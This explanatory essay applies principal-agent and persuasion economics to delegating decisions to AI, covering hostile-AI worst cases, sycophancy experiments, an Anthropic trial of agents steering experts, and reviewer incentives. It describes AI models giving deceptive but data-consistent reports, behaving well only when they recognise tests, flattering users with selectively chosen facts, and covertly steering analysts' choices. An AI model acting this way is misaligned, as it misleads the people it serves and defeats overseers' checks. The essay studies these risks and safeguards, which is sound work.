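In their model, a hospital knows what share of patients in each group, such as each age group, needs a risky treatment. It chooses which other patient attributes to reveal to the AI, without knowing how they relate to need. The AI then reports how likely patients with each attribute are to need treatment, and the hospital treats everyone whose reported probability is at least 50%. The hospital scores +1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating a patient.

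The AI's report has to fit what the hospital already knows, which is how common each attribute is and how many patients in each group need treatment. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a hostile one chooses the most harmful report that fits what the hospital knows.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients need treatment, and the hospital reveals an attribute that 400 patients have. In both the best and worst cases, these are exactly the patients who need treatment. In the best case, an aligned AI reports this, and the payoff is +400. In the worst case, a hostile AI reports that none of them needs treatment and that two thirds of the other 600 do. Two thirds of 600 is 400, so the report is consistent with the hospital's data, and the hospital treats the 600 patients who don't need it.

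A rarer attribute limits the damage. If slightly fewer than 200 patients have it, the AI can't persuade the hospital to treat the rest, because 400 patients in need would be less than half of that group.

| Patients with the revealed attribute | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| None (the AI learns nothing) | 0 | 0 |
| Just under 200 | +200 | −200 |
| 400 | +400 | −600 |

In this example, the hospital should reveal the common attribute if it gives the worst case a weight below one third, the rarer attribute if the weight is between one third and one half, and nothing if the weight is higher.

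Fudenberg and Liang prove that this pattern holds for any group where between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment. With several such groups, the hospital should switch to a rarer attribute first where need is furthest from 50%. By their formula, it should switch at a weight of 12.5% in a group where 65% need treatment, but only at about 48% in a group where 52% do. In the second group, the rarer attribute would cover 4% of patients, so the hospital would give up nearly all of the benefit. If need is below one third or above two thirds in every group, the hospital gains nothing from a compromise. It should reveal as much as an aligned AI could use if the weight is below one half, and nothing if it is above.

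These thresholds assume that correct and needless treatments count equally. In the screening case, where a missed cancer counts 50 times as much as a needless recall, the same reasoning leads to different advice. Suppose the hospital has already sorted 100,000 women using a trusted test with the same accuracy as in the running case, and is now considering a second AI that may be hostile.

| What the second AI may do | Best case | Worst case |
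|---|---|---|
| Add up to 156 recalls among the women the test cleared | Finds all 156 missed cancers: loss falls by 7,800 | Recalls 156 healthy women: loss rises by 156 |
| Cancel recalls among the 2,132 women the test flagged, using an attribute that 644 of them have | Spares all 1,488 healthy women: loss falls by 1,488 | Sends home all 644 women with cancer: loss rises by 32,200 |

The hospital could reasonably let an AI that it hardly trusts add recalls, but it should not let the same AI cancel any.

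A hospital may also know roughly how much an attribute can reveal. Fudenberg and Liang show that when at most a third of patients need treatment and the weight on the worst case is in a middle range, the best attributes can prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't. If 200 of 1,000 patients need treatment and the weight is one half, the best attribute of this kind covers about 106 patients. The best case is +106. The worst case is −83 rather than −106 because some of those patients must need treatment even then.

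The model covers a single decision, and Fudenberg and Liang leave partly aligned AIs to future work. The best case also assumes that the attribute is as useful as it could be, and the worst case assumes that it is as easy to misuse as it could be. If the common attribute in the first example had nothing to do with need, an aligned AI would add nothing and the hostile AI's lie would cause a loss of 120 instead of 600. The weight on the worst case therefore depends on more than the probability that the AI is hostile.

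### Trusting an AI with every decision

Most AIs probably fall between these extremes. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare agents by the accuracy of their beliefs, the alignment of their values and their reach (the range of decisions and options open to them). They ask when a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision, and when only decisions of a certain kind.

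If the AI shares her values and faces the same decisions, the answer to the first question is a theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. She should be willing to delegate everything exactly when she totally trusts the AI's beliefs. Total trust means that for any quantity X and any threshold t,

her expectation of X, once she learns that the AI expects at least t, is also at least t

Suppose the highest chance of disease an AI ever gives is 90%, and 80% of the patients given that figure turn out to be ill. The physician does not totally trust the AI, because when she learns that it gives a patient at least a 90% chance, she puts the chance at only 80%. If recalling a patient makes sense above 2%, the error is harmless. But if operating makes sense only above 85%, the AI will operate on patients who would be better off without surgery.

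Herrmann and colleagues then allow the AI's values to differ from the human's. They prove that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to the AI only if, after learning what it believes and values, she would agree with its ranking of any two actions whenever she strictly prefers one to the other. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the set of possible actions is rich enough. One such disagreement is enough to break the condition, because delegating every decision includes delegating the choice between the two actions they rank differently.

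Few people would trust an employee that much either. A hospital hiring a pharmacist only needs to know whether she is good at the decisions pharmacists make.

### Delegating one kind of decision

Better information can outweigh some misalignment for one kind of decision. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, a box contains −$5, $3 or $8 with equal probability, and Alice can open it or leave it closed. Alone, she opens it and gets $2 on average. Bob can first rule out one of the two amounts that aren't in the box, but he is equally likely to overvalue opening it by $4 or undervalue it by $3.

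If Bob had Alice's values, his information would raise her average to $2.33, but with his actual values she averages $1.92 when she delegates. The misalignment costs her 42 cents, more than the 33 cents his information is worth, so she should decide herself. If his information were slightly better or his values slightly closer to hers, she should delegate.

Delegating to an AI that is no better informed than a person can still be worthwhile if the AI has access to more options. In another of their examples, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three plus two better ones. They have identical beliefs and values. The average payoff is $0.67 from her boxes and $1.90 from his, so she would benefit from delegating even if he kept a dollar each time. Access to more options can also do harm, since some of the AI's options may be worse than any a person would encounter.

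Herrmann and colleagues' method of scoring such choices can favour delegation even when it loses money on average. The score is the losses from errors minus the gains from correct decisions, and in their examples a loss avoided counts as a gain. In one example, Alice pays Bob a $50 fee, which they count only when he opens a box. The score favours delegation, although Alice would lose about $2 on average and would lose nothing by leaving every box closed. The fee increases the loss from opening the bad box, so Bob gets more credit for avoiding it. Comparing average payoffs directly avoids this problem.

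### Rare, very large losses

The case for limited delegation depends on average outcomes, which a very rare event can determine. Suppose an AI improves each ordinary decision by 1 unit compared with a person, but with probability q it causes a loss of 1,000,000 units. Delegation is worthwhile only if q is below one in a million. An expert who thinks q is one in 10 million expects an average gain of 0.9 units per decision, while an expert who thinks it is one in 100,000 expects an average loss of 9.

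A principal needs many decisions to learn from experience whether the risk of disaster is low enough to delegate. After n decisions without a disaster, the principal can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below about 3/n per decision. Ten thousand such decisions would still be compatible with an average loss of 300 per decision, and ruling out a net loss would take about 3 million. These figures also assume that the AI behaves the same way throughout, which a hostile AI waiting for a better opportunity would not do. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn by trial and error when to delegate, but they accept that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

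The argument still holds in principle, because a sufficiently small risk can be worth taking. But in high-stakes cases, it depends on a probability, q, that nobody can estimate well. Restricting the AI's actions helps. Suppose a restriction reduces the largest possible loss to 1,000 and halves the gain to 0.5. Delegation is then worthwhile if q is below one in 2,000, and about 6,000 decisions without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence. A hospital might give up half of the benefit so that it can test whether the risk is low enough.

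### What instructions leave out

Even a developer who wants to give an AI the right goal may be unable to specify it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's reward function with an employment contract. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation and align its incentives perfectly with the principal's goal.

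Real contracts always have gaps because the parties can't foresee everything, writing more terms costs money, and courts can't verify some relevant facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that rewards for AI systems have gaps for much the same reasons, so developers should expect a mismatch between the reward and the real goal and design for it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) agrees that complete contracts are infeasible for AI, and notes that researchers have hardly explored what this means for language models.

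People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill the gaps. If a worker is paid only for moving boxes and a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows she could lose money, her job or her reputation if she breaks it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over.

A fixed rule such as "never break anything" wouldn't solve the problem, because breaking something might be justified if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead suggest that an AI should learn to predict which actions a community would condemn, and count that against taking them. Today's language models can often make this prediction because they have learned from a great deal of human writing. But an AI that predicts condemnation may still not give it enough weight when its reward favors the action.

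### Rewarding only what one can measure

Some gaps remain because nobody can measure what is missing, even when everyone knows what it is. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain why rewarding a measurable task can then do harm. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative thinking.

In a hypothetical example, an AI that reads medical scans spends some of its computing time finding abnormalities and some comparing each scan with the patient's older ones. A benchmark measures only the first task. The AI's value to the hospital is the product of the times spent on the two tasks, so neither task is useful without the other. For each extra unit of time that a reward leads the AI to spend finding abnormalities, it spends half a unit less comparing scans.

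| Reward for finding abnormalities | Time spent finding | Time spent comparing | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Weak | 7 | 4 | 28 |
| Strong | 11 | 2 | 22 |
| Very strong | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The benchmark score rises from row to row, but the value peaks with a fairly weak reward. Some reward helps because, at first, an extra unit spent finding abnormalities adds about 5 to the value, while losing half a unit of comparing subtracts about 2.5. If each extra unit took a full unit away from comparing, even the first would reduce the value, from 25 to 24.

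For that last case, Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer should pay a fixed wage, with no reward for performance, if the unmeasured task is essential, both tasks draw on the same attention, and the worker is willing to do some work without extra pay. The result holds even if the worker doesn't mind risk.

They also note that a principal can restrict competing activities instead of rewarding the neglected one, or split the work so that one agent does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. With the work split, the hospital could train one AI hard on finding abnormalities and leave the comparison to a physician or a second AI, whose time the benchmark doesn't affect.

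### Serving the user and serving everyone affected

In all of these models, success is measured by the principal's goal. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI directly aligned if it pursues the goals of whoever operates it, and socially aligned if it also takes into account externalities, meaning its effects on everyone else.

Suppose an AI books scans for one physician's patients. Each extra booking benefits them by 3 and harms other patients, who wait longer, by 5. A directly aligned AI makes the booking, and a socially aligned one does not. Better direct alignment would make matters worse, since the AI would find more such bookings. If the benefit were 8, both would make the booking, because social alignment requires weighing externalities rather than eliminating them. A charge of 5 per booking would lead the directly aligned AI to the right decision in both cases.

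People disagree about what society should want, and Korinek and Balwit point out that no voting rule can turn every set of individual preferences into one consistent ranking. They therefore count an AI as socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings that people broadly agree on. Rules for operators would be enough if operators followed them and fully controlled their AIs. Since neither is certain, Korinek and Balwit also favour rules that apply directly to AI systems. For example, a regulator can check a lending algorithm for bias more easily than the individual decisions of many loan officers.

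### An AI is not an employee

Much of this theory was written about employees, who have their own preferences, want a wage and can leave for another job. An AI has no use for a wage, can't resign, and gets its goals from its training. Korinek and Balwit accept that economists ask how to motivate an agent whose goals are fixed, while developers ask how to give an agent the right goals. But in both cases the principal wants certain actions and has only limited ways to change the agent. Managers also try to influence what their staff care about, and programmers have to work around the limits of existing software.

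The results that don't involve pay carry over best to AI. The cap on doses assumes only that the AI chooses the allowed option it prefers and that the physician knows its bias. An update could change that bias. If it rose from 10 to 30 mg and she kept the cap at 90 mg, the expected loss would be 633, compared with 540 under the best cap. The worst-case limits in Fudenberg and Liang's model assume even less. They cover every report that fits the hospital's data, so they also apply to an AI that is mistaken or has no goals.

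The theorems about delegating every decision don't involve pay either, but they assume the AI has consistent beliefs and values. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real systems may not have them, and expect that inconsistency would make delegation harder to justify.

The multitask result partly applies to AI. Training that rewards one task can still draw computing time or model capacity away from another. But a fixed wage works because people do some work without extra pay, and an AI has no such motive unless it is trained to have one. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage is to weaken the reward for the measured task or to stop training on it sooner.

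Other solutions depend on money. An employer can sometimes solve the incentive problem by selling the business to the employee, who then keeps all the profits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to AI by rewarding a system for the overall result. A system that labels photos on a social network, for instance, could be rewarded for the network's reputation as well as for correct labels. That would discourage offensive mistakes, but developers would have to measure the overall result, which they often couldn't do in the first place.

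Unlike employers, developers can also retrain an AI, copy it and erase its memory. Fudenberg and Liang cite a 2024 model by Chen and colleagues in which the principal mixes real tasks with tests that the AI can't tell apart from them. If the AI's memory is imperfect and there are enough tests, a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection, and the principal does as well as with an aligned one. This guarantee would fail if the AI could recognise tests, because it could then behave well only during them.

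## Advice that steers the person who receives it

Keeping the final decision only partly protects a person from an AI whose goals differ from hers, because the AI can still influence her through what it tells her. Economists call the party that provides information the sender and the one that acts on it the receiver. The sender's power depends on whether the receiver can check its messages, who chose the rule for what the sender reveals, and how well the receiver understands that rule.

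### What a biased adviser can credibly report

In the earlier dosing example, an AI knows each patient's ideal dose, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 mg, and aims for a dose 10 mg higher. Suppose the physician now asks the AI for advice and sets the dose herself. She can't verify the advice, and the AI loses nothing by giving false advice. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

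A vaguer report from the AI can be credible, but an exact figure never is, because the AI would raise it to offset any correction the person made. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in equilibrium the sender, here the AI, in effect reports only which of several ranges the true value lies in.

With a bias of 10 mg, the AI can credibly report only whether the ideal dose is below or above 30 mg. The physician then gives the average for that range, which is 15 mg or 65 mg. For a patient whose ideal dose is exactly 30 mg, the AI wants 40 mg, and both doses are 25 mg away from that. It prefers 15 mg for every patient below the boundary and 65 mg for every patient above it, so it has no reason to lie. (Textbooks usually let the state run from 0 to 1, which makes the bias 0.1 and the boundary 0.3.)

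The AI is indifferent at a boundary only if the range above it is longer than the range below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 10 mg, three ranges would need more than 0 + 40 + 80 = 120 mg, which doesn't fit into 100 mg.

| AI's bias | Ranges it can credibly distinguish | Loss if the physician decides on its advice | Loss if the AI decides freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mg | 7 | 33 | 1 |
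| 10 mg | 2 | 308 | 100 |
| 30 mg | 1 (no information) | 833 | 900 |

In this example, the physician would do better to let the AI decide whenever it can credibly tell her anything. Having the final say gives her control but also gives the AI an incentive to be vague. There is always an equilibrium in which she ignores the AI completely, as the warehouse operator ignored the robot's requests.

The cheap talk model assumes that the AI adapts its reports to how the physician interprets them. If an AI always adds 10 mg to the ideal dose, and the physician knows this, she can subtract 10 mg and give every patient the ideal dose. Cheap talk therefore describes an AI whose developers keep training it on which recommendations physicians accept better than it describes an AI that always adds the same amount.

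### Choosing in advance what to reveal

In cheap talk, the sender learns the state and then picks a message. In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits beforehand to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that the receiver understands where the information comes from and applies Bayes' rule to it.

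The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both mistakes are equally bad. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. The judge and prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate and must report the result truthfully.

An investigation that always found the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor can do better with one that implicates every guilty defendant and three innocent ones in seven. Out of 100 defendants, the results would be:

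| | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence implicates the defendant | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Evidence clears the defendant | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A defendant implicated by the evidence has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for a judge who convicts at even odds. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's posteriors average out to the prior. Here, a posterior of 50% in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40% averages to 30%. The prosecutor can choose any spread of posteriors with that average. If the judge needs a probability of guilt of t to convict, the prosecutor can achieve a conviction rate of at most 30%/t, so a stricter judge is harder to persuade. Robertson extends the example to a judge who is averse to the loss from convicting an innocent person. If that loss is twice as large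 as the gain from a correct verdict, t is 75% and the conviction rate can't exceed 40%.

The judge gets 70 of 100 verdicts right, the same number as acquitting everyone would give. So the investigation has no value to the judge, even though it is truthful and changes most of the verdicts.

The same can happen in screening. Suppose a vendor earns a fee for every recall and chooses how readily its AI flags a scan. Recall is the better choice when the probability of cancer is at least 1 in 51. Out of the 100,000 women, the vendor could have the AI flag all 800 with cancer and 40,000 without it. A flagged woman then has a probability of cancer of exactly 1 in 51, so the physician recalls all 40,800. The vendor could truthfully advertise that its AI catches 100% of cancers, but the 40,000 needless recalls add up to a loss of 40,000, the same as if the physician had recalled no one and missed every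 cancer.

Commitment gives the prosecutor this power. If he could see the truth first and then claim anything, he would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore him and acquit them all.

### One finding that looks like several

An ideal judge never does worse with the prosecutor's evidence than without it. A judge prone to correlation neglect, which means treating correlated signals as if they were independent, loses that guarantee. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) studies a sender who can send many signals to a receiver with this bias.

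Suppose the prosecutor presents the same finding in m reports. The judge understands correctly how strong each report is alone, but multiplies them as if they came from m separate investigations. If the finding implicates every guilty defendant and a share q of innocent ones, each report multiplies the judge's odds by 1/q. The prior odds are 3 to 7, so the judge convicts as long as

3/7 × (1/q)^m ≥ 1

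With more copies, each can be weaker, and the prosecutor can implicate more innocent people.

| Copies of the finding | Defendants convicted | Of these, actually guilty | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| 2 | 76% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 89% | 34% | 41% |
| 10 | 94% | 32% | 36% |

Copying is the prosecutor's best strategy here. A 2018 draft by Levy and colleagues shows that fully correlated signals are optimal when the receiver chooses between two actions. They also prove that a sender who can use more elaborate patterns of correlation and an unlimited number of signals can produce any belief in any state. The prosecutor could then make the judge almost certain that innocent defendants are guilty and guilty ones innocent.

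In Amin and colleagues' model, correlation neglect never raised the loss by more than one eighth, but that model has only one AI, which isn't trying to exploit the mistake. In the model discussed here, correlation neglect raises the share of wrong verdicts from 30% to 64%. A person who asks several chatbots built on one language model the same question could run a similar risk, even if nobody planned it.

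### Chatbots that agree with their users

A sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user believes at the time, rather than steering towards a fixed verdict. *BASIL* (2025) makes this measurable by counting a model as sycophantic if, for example, it raises its probability for a claim from 70% to 95% after hearing the user's opinion, without any new evidence. In a joint decision, however, an expert's opinion can itself be evidence, so an AI that moves towards an experienced physician's view is at fault only if it moves further than her record justifies.

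Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model sycophancy as a sampling problem. A user tells the chatbot her hypothesis and receives an example. An impartial chatbot would draw the example from the world as it is, but a sycophantic one draws it from the world as it would be if her hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know this and updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

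For example, suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a supplement works. If it works, 60% of people who take it feel better, and otherwise 40% do. She has a 70% chance of telling the chatbot that it works and a 30% chance of telling it that it doesn't, in line with her belief. The chatbot then describes a person as if what she said were true. The overall chance that this person felt better is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. A story about someone who felt better raises her belief to 78%, and a story about someone who didn't lowers it to 61%. Her average belief afterward is 0.54 × 78% + 0.46 × 61%, which is 70% again (before rounding).

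Batista and Griffiths prove in general that the average belief of many users stays where it began, whatever the truth is. But the stories push each user's belief above or below 70%, and her next statement tends to bring more stories of the same kind. If the conversations go on long enough, about 70% of users become almost certain that the supplement works, and the other 30% become almost certain that it doesn't. These shares would be the same if the supplement were useless.

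An experiment with 557 people tested the idea using a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to find the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a hypothesis, rated how likely it was to be correct from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from OpenAI's chatbot GPT-5.1.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
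|---|---|---|
| Random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the participant's hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The chatbot without special instructions had much the same effect as the one told to confirm. A fifth group talked to a chatbot that was told to praise their thinking but given no instructions about choosing sequences, and 11.8% of them found the rule. The choice of examples may therefore do more harm than the friendly tone, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two. More people dropped out of the random group before the final rating than out of the others, so the difference in confidence is less certain than its size suggests. The puzzle was abstract, and nothing depended on the answer.

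### Whether it helps to know about the flattery

A chatbot can flatter without stating anything false. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations about a claim that is either true or false. In each round, the user states a view, chosen with a probability that matches her belief in it. The chatbot sees two facts, each pointing to the truth with probability 60%, and mentions one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random. In a share π of rounds, a sycophantic chatbot instead says whatever best supports the user's view. In one version of the model it may invent a fact, while in another it must choose between the two real ones.

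Suppose a user has just stated a false view, and a randomly chosen fact would support it 40% of the time. A truthful flatterer that can choose between two random facts will have at least one that supports the view 64% of the time. If the user thinks the facts she hears are chosen at random, each supporting fact multiplies her odds on the false view by 1.5. Starting from 50%, she is over 99% sure of it after hearing 12 more facts for it than against it.

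Chandra and colleagues call this outcome a catastrophic delusional spiral and count how often it happens within 100 rounds. It almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. With one that flatters in every round and can invent facts, it happens in half of conversations. Restricting the chatbot to real facts lowers the rate, but flattering in one round out of ten still raises it significantly above the impartial level. A chatbot that invents facts at random does less harm than one that invents them to please the user, because random errors don't follow her opinions.

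They then give the user full knowledge of the chatbot's strategy except for π, how often it flatters. She has to infer π from the conversation, starting with no idea which values are more likely. Her risk is now much lower, but in many cases it is still higher than with an impartial chatbot. If the chatbot can invent facts, her risk is raised when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, then falls again from 0.6 because frequent flattery is easier to detect. If the chatbot sticks to real facts, her risk is raised at every level from 0.2 up. Selectively presented facts are harder to detect than invented ones, so a chatbot that flatters with real facts is more dangerous to informed users.

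Bayes' rule limits how often a user who knows about the flattery can become confident in a false claim. Suppose she starts with odds of 1 to 1. Averaged over all the conversations she might have, with every level of flattery equally likely, her odds in favour of the false claim stay at 1. If more than one conversation in 99 brought her to odds of 99 to 1, the average would exceed 1. So no more than about 1% of informed users can ever become 99% sure of the false claim, although the rate can be higher at some levels of flattery. This limit doesn't apply to users who don't know about the flattery.

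Awareness of flattery is therefore nearly enough to protect an ideal reasoner who understands the chatbot's strategy. But Chandra and colleagues point out that even a small excess risk could affect many people when a billion use a product. Real users may also have trouble applying what they know. Two men who became convinced of grand discoveries or revelations came to suspect their chatbots of flattery, but both carried on. Someone who reads a warning label learns that chatbots can flatter, but still knows much less than the informed user in the model.

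An Anthropic study of 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot Claude found signs of "reality distortion" in about 1 in 1,300, according to BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*. That rate doesn't show how many of these users would have held the same beliefs without a chatbot.

### A trial with randomly assigned leanings

In 2026, Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested whether experts are better protected from an AI's influence than people who chat with one about a vague suspicion. Their participants were 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of cause and effect from data. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, each used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists had to decide, for example,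 whether to calculate the results for all farms or only for those in the programme.

Four such decisions each had two reasonable options. For each, the researchers randomly chose one option and instructed the agent to argue for it. They barred it from misrepresenting the data and required it to give way if the evidence contradicted its position. The specialists did not know that the agent had been told to favor one option.

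The specialists chose the agent's option in 86% of decisions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Rates for individual decisions ranged from 81% for the choice of farms to 92% for the measure of productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*. Since the specialists went against the agent in the other 14%, reversing its leaning would have changed the choice in about 72% of decisions (86 minus 14).

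Few of the specialists acknowledged the agent's influence. When explaining their choices, 77% used the agent's arguments at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned that the arguments came from an AI. About half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. Asking experts about an AI's influence on them is therefore unlikely to reveal its extent.

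The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent leaned towards extending the programme to all farms, 54% of the specialists recommended this, compared with 36% when it leaned the other way. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the effect was significant in a simple analysis (p = 0.037) but not in the main one, which adjusted for differences between participants (p = 0.069). By that stage, the specialists had calculated results and a threshold to compare them with, which left less room for argument.

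Because the researchers assigned the leanings at random, the trial is strong evidence that the agents caused the choices. It doesn't show that the specialists made mistakes. If two options are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by following the agent, and a busy one might reasonably let a well-argued suggestion decide. The specialists also weren't irrational to listen, since they had no reason to suspect that the agent's position was random. The researchers made the leanings stronger than they would normally be and used only one task.

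Whoever sets an AI agent's leaning may be able to steer a study even if every choice the agent makes is defensible, because defensible choices can lead to different results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. Changing the persona was enough to produce different and often opposite conclusions, which tended to fit the persona's beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human research teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between teams with different ideologies.

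The trial also can't show whether the agents made the specialists' work better or worse. Three of the 50 specialists made serious methodological errors, compared with six of another 11 who worked without AI. But those 11 had chosen not to use it and were less experienced on average, so the groups aren't comparable.

Researchers need questions with known answers to measure error. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 participants answered hard questions and could admit that they didn't know. They did so much less often when they saw AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones helped only slightly. The study shows that bad advice can cause errors, but the participants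 weren't specialists and the AI was always wrong. A trial that gave specialists both good and bad advice on problems with known answers would address both limits. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) uses such problems to test AI agents on their own, with simulated data on hospital mergers in which the true effects are known.

### Rules for what the AI has to reveal

A commitment to a disclosure rule helps the receiver only if she, or someone acting for her, chooses the rule. The prosecutor's commitment was completely reliable, but he chose what to investigate, and his evidence did not improve the judge's decisions on average. A hospital should therefore set the threshold for an AI's flags itself, or ask for the underlying probability and apply its own threshold.

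The adviser must also be unable to break the rule unnoticed. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* analyses a sender who can sometimes replace the official report with any message, without the receiver's knowledge. Suppose the prosecutor promises to report the truth about every defendant but secretly reports "guilty" in a share s of cases, regardless of the facts. If 70% of defendants are innocent, a judge who follows the reports is right in 1 − 0.7s of cases. When the prosecutor cheats in 10% of cases, the judge is still right 93% of the time. At 43%, following the reports is no more accurate than acquitting everyone. Audits don't have to catch every violation, but they have to keep the share of violations well below 43%.

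When the receiver can verify evidence, a rule may not be necessary. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a family of models back to 1981 in which a sender can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the dosing AI can prove each patient's ideal dose and wants the dose to be high. If it proves nothing, the physician should suspect that the ideal dose is low. The AI therefore reveals the higher doses. Silence then suggests an even lower dose, so the AI reveals more of the remaining doses, until it has revealed almost all of them. This works only if the physician knows that the AI has the evidence. A chatbot user who sees one supporting fact can't tell what the chatbot left out.

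### Competing advisers

Two truthful advisers can correct each other if they want opposite conclusions. In the simulation with two facts, adding a second chatbot that always looks for evidence against the user's view lets her learn everything the chatbots know. If the facts point in different directions, she hears one from each side, and they cancel out. If both point the same way, both chatbots have to report evidence for that side, and she can infer what both facts show.

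But the chatbots need to be able to present enough of their evidence. If there were ten facts and each chatbot could mention only one, both would have something to report more than 99% of the time, even when nine of the facts pointed the same way, so the user would learn almost nothing. A physician who has one minute per scan faces this problem if two AIs each show her their strongest argument.

Advisers who share a leaning don't compete, so two chatbots that both flatter the user give her two supporting facts instead of one. If both facts rest on the same evidence and she treats them as independent, a mistake called correlation neglect, she is misled further. Even opposed advisers can mislead a receiver who makes this mistake. *Polarized extremes and the confused centre*, a study of election campaigns by Levy and colleagues, finds that competition between targeted campaigns can drive voters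 with extreme views further apart when they don't realise that the campaigns' messages are correlated.

Where several options are defensible, an organisation could have agents run every combination. The trial's four decisions had two options each, which makes 16 possible analyses. If all 16 support extending the programme, the agent's leaning doesn't matter. If only half do, the cooperative should know that before it decides.

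### Judging before seeing the advice

People can also form their own view before they hear the AI's. In the trial, some specialists had already expressed a preference when the agent argued for an option. According to Mediafax, they switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. The agent's leaning therefore changed the choice in roughly 54% of these cases, compared with 72% of all decisions. This suggests that forming a view first protects people only a little. Even that benefit may be overstated, because the researchers didn't decide at random who would state a preference, and people who do so unprompted may feel more strongly about the question.

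A prior judgement is useful only if it rests on evidence. A specialist with a good reason for an option can test the agent's arguments against that reason, while one who picked an option on a whim has little to test them against. Writing down the reason, and what would count against it, should therefore help more than writing down only the choice.

A person using a flattering AI should also keep her judgement to herself. A chatbot without access to her view can't select evidence to fit it, which is why the random sequences in the number puzzle were so much more informative. But the AI then can't respond to her particular evidence, which the agreement protocols described earlier require it to do. A hospital could avoid this conflict by recording the person's and the AI's assessments separately and combining them with a formula based on past cases.

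When an agent does the analysis, what the user tells it matters. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) examines agents whose conclusions shift with how a task is framed. In a medical example, the researchers told the agents exactly which effect to estimate. In one version, they also identified the variables that didn't belong in the analysis because they were measured after the exposure. They conclude that such instructions may reduce the influence of framing, provided that the user knows what the right analysis is. A user who specifies the method but not the answer she hopes for gives the agent less discretion and less information about which answer would please her.

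## Why overseers stop checking

Most safeguards against a mistaken or biased AI need a person to check its work. An employer can rarely see how carefully a reviewer does this, which creates moral hazard. In the simplest model, the problem gets worse as the AI improves.

### What it takes to make checking worthwhile

Suppose a company pays a reviewer w for each item in which no failure later appears, and nothing if one does. Checking an item takes time and effort worth c to her. The AI fails with probability p, and checking catches a share d of its failures.

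If she approves everything unread, she earns w with probability 1 − p. If she checks, she earns it with probability 1 − p(1 − d). Checking raises her chance of payment by p × d, so it is worth her effort only if

w ≥ c / (p × d)

If checking an item costs the reviewer $1 and catches 80% of failures, the company must pay her a w of at least $125 per item when the AI fails once in 100 items, and $1,250 when it fails once in 1,000. Almost all of that is profit for her. If only half of the missed failures come to light, the company has to pay twice as much.

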